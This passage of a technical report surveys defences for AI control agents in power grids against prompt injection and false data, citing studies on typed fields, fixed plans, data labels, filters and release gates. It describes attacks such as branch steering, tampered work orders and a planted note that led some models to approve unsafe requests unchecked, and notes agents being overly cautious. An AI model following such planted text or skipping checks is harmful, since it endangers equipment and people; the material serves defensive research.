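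Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested the version with fixed fields. Their reader could return only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They also capped list length, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

| Agent's task | Attack success, without and with the design | Tasks completed, without and with the design |
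|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0.0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings by email | 63.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% → 0.0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The meeting task most resembles the solar request. The agent had to agree on a time with another party, who sent hostile emails asking for private calendar entries. The reader passed on only time slots from a fixed list, which did not reduce the agent's performance. Restricting bug reports hurt performance more, because programmers rely on the explanation and the reader could return only a category, a file and some line numbers. The effect on performance therefore depends on how much of the useful content fits the permitted format, and kilowatts at stated times fit well.

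The zeros in the table are more dependable than a filter's perfect score because the permitted values cannot hold an instruction, so the result doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Jacob and colleagues point out that hostile text could still make the reader fill in the form misleadingly.

Designs from 2026 differ mainly in how they treat answers that can't be expressed as a number or list. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and a maximum for every number its reader returns. If an answer must be free text, a person sees the agent's question, the source text and the proposed answer, then approves, edits or rejects the answer.

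*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows text in the fields. The main agent must specify the fields it needs before a tool runs, and a short-lived worker agent then reads the result and fills them in. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and general office work, this separation alone cut attack success from 30.66% to 2.19%, but completed tasks also fell from 63.54% to 56.10%. Adding a model that checks the worker's riskier actions and another that removes suspicious passages lowered attack success to 0.78% and raised completed tasks to 64.36%, slightly above the original rate. Wen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a text field can still carry an attacker's words to the main agent.

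The timing of an attack also mattered in tests of an undefended agent. In tasks with four rounds, planted text succeeded 60.53% of the time when it arrived in the first round and 15.38% when it arrived in the second. An agent rereads its whole context at every step, so earlier text has more chances to influence it. If a control agent keeps the morning's messages in its context all day, each message has many chances to do so.

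### Fixing the plan before reading the message

With a separate reader, the acting model still chooses its next step after seeing the values. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, settles the steps beforehand. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program.
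2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. Where the program needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter calls a reader without tools and stores the answer in a variable. The privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
5. Before every tool call, a rule for that tool uses these records to allow or deny the call.

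In the solar example, the trusted request would be the engineer's standing order to assess whatever the aggregator sends. The program would extract the units and kilowatts, calculate the resulting voltage, compare it with 1.05 per unit, and either refuse or refer the result for approval. The aggregator's message could change only the values that go into the calculation, and could not remove the calculation or add a step.

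Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.97% of its tasks, less than half the undefended rate. The test may understate CaMeL's performance, because they were promoting a rival design and used a small model. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also cites losses of up to 30% from the original tests of CaMeL and a similar system. Planning ahead is hard when the task depends on text the agent hasn't read yet, as when a user asks it to do whatever is on a to-do list. Assessing an export request takes the same steps every day, so the loss should be smaller.

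CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their software turns the program into a map of every path it could take, then tests the map against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. A rule for the solar operator might be:

A[ ¬raise_limit U voltage_check ]

A means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so no path may raise a limit until the voltage check has run. If a path breaks the rule, the software returns it, and the planning model can use it to repair the program. The software treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans. It can establish that the voltage check comes first, but not that the voltage is acceptable, because that depends on numbers that exist only when the plan runs.

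*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its plans must cover in advance what might appear there. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

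They also identified a weakness they call branch steering, in which an attacker who cannot add steps to a plan supplies a false observation that makes the agent follow the wrong existing branch. In one of their attacks, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to another website. The solar operator's plan would have the same weakness if it used a quicker voltage check whenever a message gave maintenance as the reason. Branches that affect safety should depend on the operator's own measurements.

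### Labels that follow data

CaMeL's records of origin are a form of information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where data with a given label may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that uses such labels while letting the agent plan one step at a time.

Each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from several pieces takes the least trusted label among them:

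T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining the two labels. If the agent adds the aggregator's 5 kilowatts to a reading from the operator's own meter, the sum is untrusted. FIDES prevents leaks with a second set of labels that records who may read the data.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a model without tools about its contents, or open it. Opening it makes the planner's whole context untrusted from then on. Before a sensitive action, software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. A stricter rule can require every value used in the action to be trusted as well.

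The labels help against the injected data described earlier, in which a message contains figures falsely presented as the operator's. Ordinary software assigns the labels and stores them outside the text that the model reads, so nothing written in a message can get it labeled as a meter reading. The operator still has to label its sources correctly, because if it marks a vendor's cloud feed as trusted, any false readings in that feed will be labeled as trusted too.

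On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent running on GPT-4o and never against FIDES with its checks on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the model sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions in it. The table compares the basic agent without checks to FIDES with checks in runs without attacks.

| Type of task | Basic agent: tasks completed | FIDES: tasks completed |
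|---|---|---|
| General office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Stronger models narrow the gap. With o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design. In those tasks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the labels are meant to prevent.

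The solar request has the same problem. The 5-kilowatt figure is untrusted because it comes from outside, and changing an export limit is a sensitive action. Under the stricter rule, the operator's agent could never grant a request using the aggregator's own number. Costa and colleagues propose adding the data's type to its label. An untrusted true-or-false answer carries only one bit of information, so a rule could let it influence actions that untrusted prose may not. They did not test this option. By the same reasoning, the operator could accept an untrusted number between 0.5 and 10 if a separate check then decides whether it is safe.

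*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines labels with a fixed plan. A planning model writes the plan in a small language with only six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, software checks the structure of the whole plan and then follows the labels through it. If a check fails, the task ends without a second attempt at a plan. *SPA* therefore applies full recognition to the agent's plan but not to the message.

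With the fixed plan alone, four of the 949 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded (0.4%). Turning on the label checks stopped those four but lowered the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because legitimate tasks needed outside data for sensitive actions. For an agent whose plan is already fixed, that is a large loss for stopping so few attacks, unless one success could do serious damage.

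SPA also keeps the labels on stored data. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday, and the account number is still labeled untrusted when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice on Tuesday. A grid operator would need the same protection if its agent compared new requests with old ones, as CAISO's agents do with outage records.

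Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, try to reduce how often such an agent has to ask a person for approval. Their agent, Prudentia, knows the labels and rules and plans around them. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data once, instead of approving every action that depends on it, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. But each decision matters more with endorsement, because if an engineer endorses the aggregator's message and overlooks one sentence, the agent will treat that sentence as trusted too.

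### Filters and paraphrasing

A filter is easier to add than any of these designs because it doesn't require changing the agent. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a filter from the security company ProtectAI cut attack success from 30.66% to 6.84%, but task completion fell from 63.54% to 40.64%. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a ProtectAI filter cut task completion from 85% to 40% when nobody was attacking. These filters therefore reduce usefulness about as much as the stricter designs do, but without their guarantee. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attackers beat a combination of two defences every time and 12 others with similar ease.

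Having another model paraphrase a message before the agent reads it can break attacks that depend on exact wording, but a faithful paraphrase keeps any harmful instruction the message contains. In Lupinacci and colleagues' malware tests, an agent passed on a harmful command without the manipulative text around it, and the next agent still ran it. The paraphrasing model also has to read the hostile text, which exposes it to the attack.

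A stricter version deletes anything that looks like an instruction. When Wen and colleagues applied this to every tool result, attack success fell to 0.18%, but the agent completed only 50.85% of its tasks. It completed 64.36% when they applied the deletion only after the agent attempted something suspicious. This measure would work poorly for the solar request, because "please raise their export limits" is an instruction, and deleting it would leave nothing to assess.

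Ying and colleagues instead used a model to check the agent's actions. Without access to the outside text, the checker compares each proposed tool call with the developer's rules, the user's request and a summary of earlier steps. Attack success fell to 0.65% and the agent completed only slightly fewer tasks, but the researchers tested only fixed attacks. For the solar operator, such a checker could detect an agent trying to change the regulator's set point, but it could not check whether 5 kilowatts was the right figure, because the engineer's standing order contains no figure to compare it with.

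### What a valid message can still do

A schema keeps text out only if none of its fields can hold text. The industrial protocols described earlier have optional comment fields, and names, though less obvious, can also contain text. A customer might choose the name of a solar unit, and an agent that reads a list of units reads the names too. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which limits what programming agents may do, does not evaluate injection through file names. Jacob and colleagues avoided the problem in their bug-fixing test by numbering the files beforehand and letting the reader return only the number. The unit numbers in the solar form work the same way. The operator can store comments for engineers and keep them out of the agent's context.

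A reader can also fill in the form wrongly even without an attack. It might turn "until four" into 04:00, which the rules would catch because the end would come before the start. It might also enter 5 kilowatts as 0.5, which the rules would miss. Kolluri and colleagues make the same point about labels, which give no protection when a model misinterprets its task. Having the aggregator's software fill in the form directly avoids this error, so the operator should use a reader only for material that has no typed version.

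The most serious gap is that a valid message can contain a harmful request. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested agents that could run commands and change files on a computer. The agents had to submit each action in a structured form, and a separate gate had to approve the exact command before it ran. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate also blocked 11.1% of legitimate actions.

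The typed solar request is for 20 kilowatts in total, which would raise the voltage by about 0.7% to 2% at the rate cited earlier. Whether that is safe depends on the voltage where the units connect. If it is 1.02 per unit, the request would raise it to between 1.027 and 1.040, which is safe. If it is 1.04, the same request would raise it to between 1.047 and 1.060, and most of that range is above the limit.

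## What can be checked before a command is released

Whether the 20-kilowatt solar request is safe depends on the voltage where the units connect, so the operator has to work out the resulting voltage before changing any export limit. A release gate does this outside the agent. It predicts the effect of the agent's proposed command with a network twin (a computer model of the physical system), then releases the command to the equipment or blocks it. Protective devices without AI may still act if the gate makes a mistake, and some operators also require an engineer to approve the change.

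### A gate that calculates the result

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives an example of an unsafe command that passes a format check. A tampered work order tells an agent to open a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The command passes because it names a real line and a permitted action. But opening the line could overload the other lines that pick up its power, or disconnect part of the network from the rest.

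In Rafy's design, the agent has no credentials for the equipment. It can only propose one typed command at a time: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one point, or do nothing. The gate tries the command on a copy of the grid's current state and applies this rule:

release(x, a) = [a is well formed] × [f(x, a) ∈ S]

Here x is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed command, f(x, a) is the state the twin predicts afterwards, and S is the set of safe states. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the gate releases a command only when both statements are true. In a safe state, the network is connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and any disconnected load is within a set limit, with a separate limit for critical customers. If a command fails, the grid stays as it is, and the gate sends a human operator,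 or a separately certified controller, a list of the limits the command would break.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid out of S if three assumptions hold:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The twin exactly predicts every quantity that the safety rules use.

The proof holds regardless of what text led the agent to propose the command. An operator can work towards meeting the first two assumptions by controlling credentials and network connections, although an AI tool on an engineer's laptop with its own SCADA session would violate the first. No model of a real grid fully meets the third.

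Rafy tested the gate on a standard model of a small transmission grid with 14 connection points and five generators. Four methods received the same proposals in 500 trials with an attack and 500 without.

| Method | Unsafe commands released, 500 attacked trials | Unsafe commands released, 500 ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 | 40 |
| Check of the command's format | 421 | 40 |
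| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| Network twin | 0 | 0 |

The text filter caught attacks that contained telltale phrases but missed those that were disguised or embedded in a retrieved procedure. It also let through all 40 unsafe commands in the ordinary trials, which contained no attacks. The twin stopped those too, because it checks what a command would do, regardless of the reason for it. It blocked no safe commands, and 95% of its checks took less than half a millisecond.

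This test did not use a language model. Rafy programmed a random source to pick an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack, so the figure of 421 reflects that setting and does not measure how often a real agent would be misled. The zero shows only that the software follows its own rule, because the same twin, with the same limits, determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones to release.

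### When the twin's figures are wrong

In Rafy's more informative experiment, the gate used an inaccurate model. In one version, the electricity use at each point differed from the measured value by up to a set percentage. In another, every line could carry less power than the model assumed. The table shows how many truly unsafe commands the gate released in each version.

| Size of the error | Load measurements wrong by up to this much | Real line ratings this far below the model |
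|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the load measurements did less damage than wrong line ratings. Some measurements were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out, while the ratings all erred in the same direction. If the model lists a line at 100 megawatts and its real rating is 80, the gate will approve a command that loads it to 90.

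Rafy suggests using cautious ratings, checking that measurements are recent, and setting stricter thresholds for release. Each would stop more unsafe commands but also reject more safe ones, and the grid operator has to choose the balance.

The tested version could not check the solar request because it uses a simplified calculation, DC power flow, that covers active power and line loading but not voltage. It also checks one command at a time, so it could miss a harmful sequence of commands that each look safe. The rules in the simulated nuclear control room had the same weakness.

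### An agent and a gate that share false data

Xia's simulated distribution grid has a twin that does calculate voltage, and Xia examines what happens when someone falsifies the data behind it. A distribution feeder has few sensors, so software called a state estimator combines SCADA readings, telemetry from the solar units and forecasts of customers' consumption to estimate the most likely voltage at every point. The agent and the gate both use this estimate and the same records of how the network is wired. If the shared data is false, the agent may propose an unsafe change and the gate may approve it, which Xia calls a shared-evidence failure.

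The solar request illustrates this, with invented figures. False telemetry has led the estimator to estimate a voltage of 1.028 per unit at the units. The twin predicts that the extra 20 kilowatts would raise the voltage by 0.012. A separate meter on the same stretch of line, which doesn't report through the solar vendor, reads 1.041.

| Starting voltage | Predicted rise | Predicted voltage | Decision (limit 1.050) |
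|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate: 1.028 | 0.012 | 1.040 | Approve |
| Independent meter: 1.041 | 0.012 | 1.053 | Reject |

The twin calculates correctly in both rows. An agent that repeated the first calculation would agree with the gate, but this would add no assurance because both started from the same 1.028. A safety margin might not help either, since the first calculation would still pass if the operator lowered the limit by 0.5%, to about 1.045.

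Operators normally look for false readings with bad-data detection, which flags measurements that disagree with the rest. This works where measurements overlap. On Xia's feeder, few other measurements overlapped with the solar units' own readings, so false ones could shift the estimate without being flagged. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors, so the threat is realistic enough to take seriously.

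When telemetry had not been falsified, a twin gate with bad-data detection approved 3% of unsafe requests, none of which exceeded the voltage limit by more than 0.5%, and rejected 3% of safe ones. It performed much worse with falsified telemetry.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false telemetry | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
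| The same with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Fresh readings from the solar units | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters, voltage recalculated from them | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus a trial release | 3.1% | 22% |

Asking the solar units again was useless, because the attacker controlled the channel to them and could repeat the false answer. Wide margins helped only when they also rejected most or all of the safe requests.

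### How the independent check works

Xia's gate first requires the ordinary twin check to pass. It then reads four smart meters, which report to the utility separately from the solar vendors' clouds, and applies this test to each:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

The gate chooses the meters where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise. Choosing those with the highest estimated voltage would be less safe, because false data can make the worst spot look normal. In the version without a trial release, choosing by estimated voltage increased unsafe approvals from 3.2% to 15%.

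How the gate uses the readings also matters. Checking for a large gap between the readings and the estimate still let through 58% of unsafe requests, because a small falsification can fall within the meters' normal error. Xia also compared feeding the readings into the state estimator with a direct test, in which a single meter can override the estimate. When both were tuned to similar rates of false rejection, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct test 8%. The estimator did worse because it blends four genuine readings with many false ones. An estimator that gave all solar telemetry very little weight approved about 10%, but the operator would have to know in advance which channel to distrust.

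For the trial release, the gate grants a quarter or half of the request and checks whether the voltage at the meters changes as predicted. If half the solar request should raise the voltage by 0.006 and the meters show a rise of 0.009, something in the model is wrong. A meter that always reads slightly high doesn't affect this comparison, because its error is the same before and after the release.

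The trial release added almost nothing against false telemetry, but it helped when the utility's records were wrong, for example when they listed a solar unit on the wrong phase of the line. With that error, the ordinary twin gate approved 42% of unsafe requests, the meter test 28%, and the meter test with a trial release 12%. The remaining 12% shows how hard it is to make a check fully independent. The smart meters use a separate channel, but the utility relies on the same faulty records to work out which phase each meter measures.

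The drawback is a 22% rejection rate for safe requests, although Xia placed every safe request within 1% of the limit. The meter test rejected 56% of those within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those more than 0.75% away. If the meter in the invented case read 0.3% too high, the true voltage would be about 1.038, and the full request would bring it to just under 1.050. Rejecting the request would then be a small mistake, and the operator could still grant part of it. An operator could also use the extra test only for requests that come close to the limit.

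In Xia's tests, reading sixteen meters instead of one cut the share of unsafe requests approved from 19% to 0.2%, but raised false rejections from 11% to 37%. False rejections rose because each added meter is another chance for an error to cross the limit.

### Attacks designed for the new gate

The 3.1% figure comes from attacks Xia designed against the ordinary twin gate. When Xia designed attacks against the independent gate, 87% of unsafe requests got through. That gate no longer relied on the estimated voltage, but it still predicted the voltage rise partly from the solar units' telemetry. Xia changed the calculation to start from the export limits the operator had set. Attacks designed against the repaired gate then got 20% of unsafe requests through on a new set of cases.

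Most of those requests exceeded the limit only slightly. Among the 39 that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5%, the attacks got 1.7% through. Xia's attacker was also unusually well informed. It controlled the solar telemetry and had full knowledge of the grid model and the gate's settings. But it searched a fixed list of methods, and an attacker that devised new ones might do better. The study also tested only one feeder in a steady state, without the effects of passing clouds and switching equipment.

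An operator should therefore not read 3.1% as the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. The gate needs to be designed so that every figure in its safety calculation has a known source, including figures it produces itself.

### Language models with access to the meters

An agent that can read the independent meters itself may not need a gate. Xia tested this by giving three Claude models tools to run the estimator and the twin, read up to 12 meters, and make a trial release. The models could then approve, partly approve, reject or refer a request. Under false telemetry, a simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request. Without a gate, the agents read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs, noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or referred the requests. None of the 174 unsafe requests in these runs ended with the voltage above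 the limit.

This good behaviour was easy to disrupt. A note from the aggregator saying that verification was unnecessary led to the three unsafe approvals mentioned earlier. Haiku 5.5 approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet 5.5 approved one of the 29 after reading twelve meters, all at the requesting units and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Writing the checking rules into the agents' instructions stopped full approvals of unsafe requests under false telemetry but had no clear benefit under wrong phase records. Violations under wrong phase records went from four to one for Haiku, from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus 5.5, differences that could easily be chance.

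Xia then applied the independent gate to the decisions the agents had made without one. The gate removed seven violations and added none. It reduced export only slightly, because the agents were already more cautious than the gate. On safe requests, they released 68% to 76% of the export customers had asked for, while the trusting script behind the same gate released 96%. A control agent can therefore be too cautious, which here wastes solar power.

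In a final experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them, even when the note included an instruction to skip it. Requiring the gate's approval did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 without the requirement and 12 with it, and Sonnet had 11 and 14, out of 164 unsafe requests each. Apart from one trial release that went slightly over the limit, every violation came from a change that the gate had wrongly approved.

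A compulsory gate is worthwhile even when agents use it willingly. Xia tried only one note with these two models, and the earlier results on prompt injection suggest that someone could find more persuasive text. Making the gate compulsory reduced the safe export released by 2 to 5 percentage points, which is a modest loss for a check that agents can't be persuaded to skip.

### Protection that needs no AI

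A bad command that passes the gate may still trigger the interlocks, protective relays and safety instrumented systems described earlier. They respond to the state of the equipment, so persuasive text has no effect on them.

Protective devices guard against particular dangers, and a bad command may fall outside all of them. A relay that disconnects a line during a fault might not react to a voltage of 1.053 per unit, which is above the allowed band but isn't a fault. For the solar request, the most relevant backstop is the inverters' automatic disconnection, but the solar power is lost when they disconnect.

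Safety systems also need protection. In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the plant's office network through its control network to the safety system. They gained complete remote control of it, which could have led to serious damage or deaths if the plant had then entered a dangerous state.

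The plant shut down safely instead, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* presents the shutdown as the safety system behaving as it should, and blames the break-in on several security lapses. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that the system started the shutdown when a check of its code failed. The FBI adds that the anomaly the controllers detected came from bugs in the malware. The accounts are compatible, but the FBI's is less comforting because better-written malware might not have triggered the shutdown.

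Triton involved no AI agent, but it shows how a network connection can make a safety system that was meant to be independent rely on the security of the systems around it. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and never connecting their engineering workstations to any other network. Programs that need data from a safety system should receive it through a one-way gateway. The FBI also recommends controlling the physical keys that allow controllers to be reprogrammed, and showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in programming mode.

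A plant's control agent should have no route to the safety system's settings, even through a tool it is never supposed to use. If the agent needs to know that a shutdown has occurred, a one-way gateway can send it that information without giving it any way to prevent the next shutdown.

### What a human approver sees

In both Rafy and Xia, a person decides what to do when a gate rejects a command. Under official guidance, people should take part in critical decisions. How much human review adds depends on what the person can see and whether the system waits for an answer.

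Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant around a model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model chooses among nine analysis tools and explains the results. A governance layer, which is ordinary software that the model can't bypass, enforces four rules:

- Only tools on an approved list can run.
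- The agent cannot exceed a set number of steps.
- Any tool with side effects needs the operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer's results block comes from the calculation software or the validated request.

The operator approves an action with an on-screen control, not in the chat, so a message there claiming that somebody has already approved the action has no effect. Each approval works once, expires after five minutes by default, and covers only the exact tool and inputs displayed.

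The rules held in all 1,416 runs across four models, including runs with planted instructions, false claims of authority and attempts to reuse an old approval. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the main model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The actions were forecasts and a simulated line loss, so no equipment on a real grid was operated. This shows that software can reliably make an agent wait. Human approval depends on that wait, but the wait alone doesn't make the approval useful.

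The fourth rule deals with part of the problem of misleading summaries. It requires the model to refer to each calculated result by a label, and the layer inserts the value with its unit, time and source. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain rendering of the results. Without the layer, the calculations fully supported the numbers in only 107 of 273 answers, and the model invented values for data that did not exist.

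An assistant can calculate a number correctly but for a different question from the one the operator asked. In 11 of 310 runs on ordinary analysis tasks, the assistant chose the wrong data or inputs, for example by retrieving a solar forecast when the operator had asked about wind. Anyone who read the label could have seen each mistake. In another three runs, the model asked for approval to simulate the loss of one line when the request had named two. An engineer who checked only that the proposal concerned a line outage would have approved the wrong study.

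The sentences around the numbers remain the model's own. Attackers in the prompt injection competition often succeeded in making an agent act and then hide it in its reply, so an engineer shouldn't have to rely on those sentences. For the invented solar case, the screen could separate them like this:

| On the screen | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 5 kW more at units 3, 7, 8 and 12, from 12:00 to 16:00 | Typed message |
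| Estimated voltage | 1.028 | State estimator |
| Metered voltage | 1.041, read at 11:52 | Independent meter |
| Predicted rise | 0.012 | Network twin |
| Check | 1.053, above the limit of 1.050 | Release gate |
| Comment | The feeder appears to have room | Language model |

The first five rows would show that the comment is wrong. If the engineer saw only the comment and an approval button, the agent could pass the aggregator's mistaken assurance on to the person who was meant to catch it.

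The approval also needs to match conditions when the change takes effect. A cloud can clear and the voltage can rise within five minutes, so the gate should repeat its calculation after the engineer approves.

Records help to reconstruct afterwards what an AI system read and did, which most utilities reportedly cannot do. Mylonas and colleagues' system logs every tool call, blocked request and approval. Rafy's gate chains its records by giving each one a fingerprint that depends on the one before, so altering an old decision breaks the rest of the chain.

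### Approval fatigue and time pressure

All of these designs fall back on a person, but none of the experiments measured how well a person performs that role. In Mylonas and colleagues' experiment, the test program gave the operator's approvals. A simple program also replaced the human approver in the nuclear control room test, and Rafy and Xia's experiment stopped where a rejected command would reach a person.

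NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without reading. This could affect engineers as well as the owners of solar panels. The law firm Pillsbury notes in its summary of the December 2025 guidance that false alarms from AI can add to operators' workload and distract them from critical decisions.

A gate can produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator receives 100 requests close to the voltage limit, of which 90 are safe. At Xia's rates, the gate would reject about 20 of the safe requests and nearly all of the ten unsafe ones. Two out of three rejections that reached the engineer would then be false alarms, and after seeing enough of them the engineer might start overriding the gate by habit. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, as in Xia's test, fewer than one in five rejections would be false alarms. The mix of requests on a real feeder therefore affects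 how people will treat the gate, and an operator can measure that mix before giving anyone an override button.

Two measures could reduce the number of decisions sent to people. The Prudentia design asks for approval of a piece of data only once, which roughly halved the number of approvals compared with an earlier system. The solar operator could also offer the aggregator the largest increase that passes the check, which would settle many borderline cases without an engineer. Neither measure is evidence that people judge the remaining requests well.

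Time pressure depends on the process. Xia notes that an on-demand meter reading takes minutes, which is acceptable for a change that will last until four o'clock. If nobody answers the solar request, the existing limits stay in force and the owners lose some income. Waiting is more dangerous when a transformer is overheating and the request is to reduce output. An operator should therefore decide beforehand, for each type of command, what happens when an approval expires.

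Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room experiment that will compare people working with and without the assistant. The experiment will measure their speed, errors and trust, and whether they notice when the assistant has used the wrong data. Until someone publishes such results, an operator can't assign a success rate to human approval and should not treat it as a substitute for the gate.

### Readiness to run by hand

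If the agent, the gate or the data behind them fails, people may have to take over the process. CISA and its partners expect plants to be able to do this, but many may not be ready. In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours, while 34% said they partly could and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

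Senior security executives were more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office systems, and 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives responded. Seven security vendors sponsored the research, and the figures are respondents' estimates, not trial results.

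Even so, it matters that 40% did not know, because a plant can find out by practising. Hinton reports that 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. The drills may also leave out the people who are needed most. According to Zorz, executives said their exercises required office IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers and front-line operators in only 58%. And 68% of practitioners said losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or put operations at severe risk.

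Control agents could make this worse. CyberScoop highlights a warning in the December 2025 guidance that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The guidance encourages training people to check an AI system's output against other sensors, for example by comparing a reported compressor fault with readings taken on the plant floor. The same habit would also help an engineer decide whether to approve a command, since it provides a separate measurement, as the independent meter does.

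Operators may also choose to disconnect. SecurityWeek reports that CISA, through its CI Fortify programme, asks them to prepare to deliver essential services for weeks or months without outside connections. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* adds that CISA wants them to practise switching to manual operation in drills, not just document it.

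The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns in its July guidance on isolating such systems that disconnecting them starts manual processes and interrupts automatic links, including those with other utilities. It recommends agreeing on plans with those partners beforehand and testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss dependencies between them.

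For the solar operator, isolation would cut off the aggregator's requests and possibly the smart meter readings that the gate uses. A gate without fresh readings should refuse increases, which would leave the current limits in place. Those limits might be too high for the next sunny day with lower demand. The fallback plan therefore needs lower fixed limits that the units can apply without outside messages, and an engineer who knows how to set them.

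## Should a control agent accept natural language from outside?

An operator can verify who sent a message, restrict its form and check any resulting command, but it must still decide whether its control agent should read another organisation's prose. Under a typed-only policy, the agent never reads it. Under a read-and-report policy, a model with no authority over equipment reads the prose and reports to a person, who decides. Under an effect-check policy, the control agent reads the prose itself, and the operator relies on a release gate to stop unsafe commands.

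Few published works defend any of these as a general policy for industrial control. Most argue for a message format, a workflow or a gate, so reading them as support for a whole policy is partly an interpretation.

### Typed messages only

The best reason to refuse free text is that nobody can check in advance what it will do. *CBCL* (2026) proposes a restricted language for messages between AI agents, building on the language-theoretic security described earlier. It argues that no program can decide in every case whether an arbitrary sentence will cause harmful behaviour. CBCL starts with eight basic kinds of message, and agents can teach each other new vocabulary for a particular subject. Rules such as a ban on circular definitions keep the language simple enough for ordinary software to check every message in full.

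An operator doesn't need such a strong claim. A particular model answers a short note in a finite time, so testing every possible note is possible in principle. But there are about 10²⁸⁶ notes of 200 lower-case letters and spaces, so in practice tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

*CoordX Types* (2026) repeats a related rule, that an input language should be no more powerful than the task needs. The solar request needs only unit numbers, kilowatts and times, so by this rule it shouldn't be in prose. In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after other protections.

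A typed-only policy does not protect against false numbers, so it still needs a good gate. Xia found that the ordinary twin gate approved 39% of unsafe requests, compared with 3% for the gate with independent meters, even when attackers could falsify only the readings of the units that made the request. An attacker with this limit resembles a single compromised aggregator.

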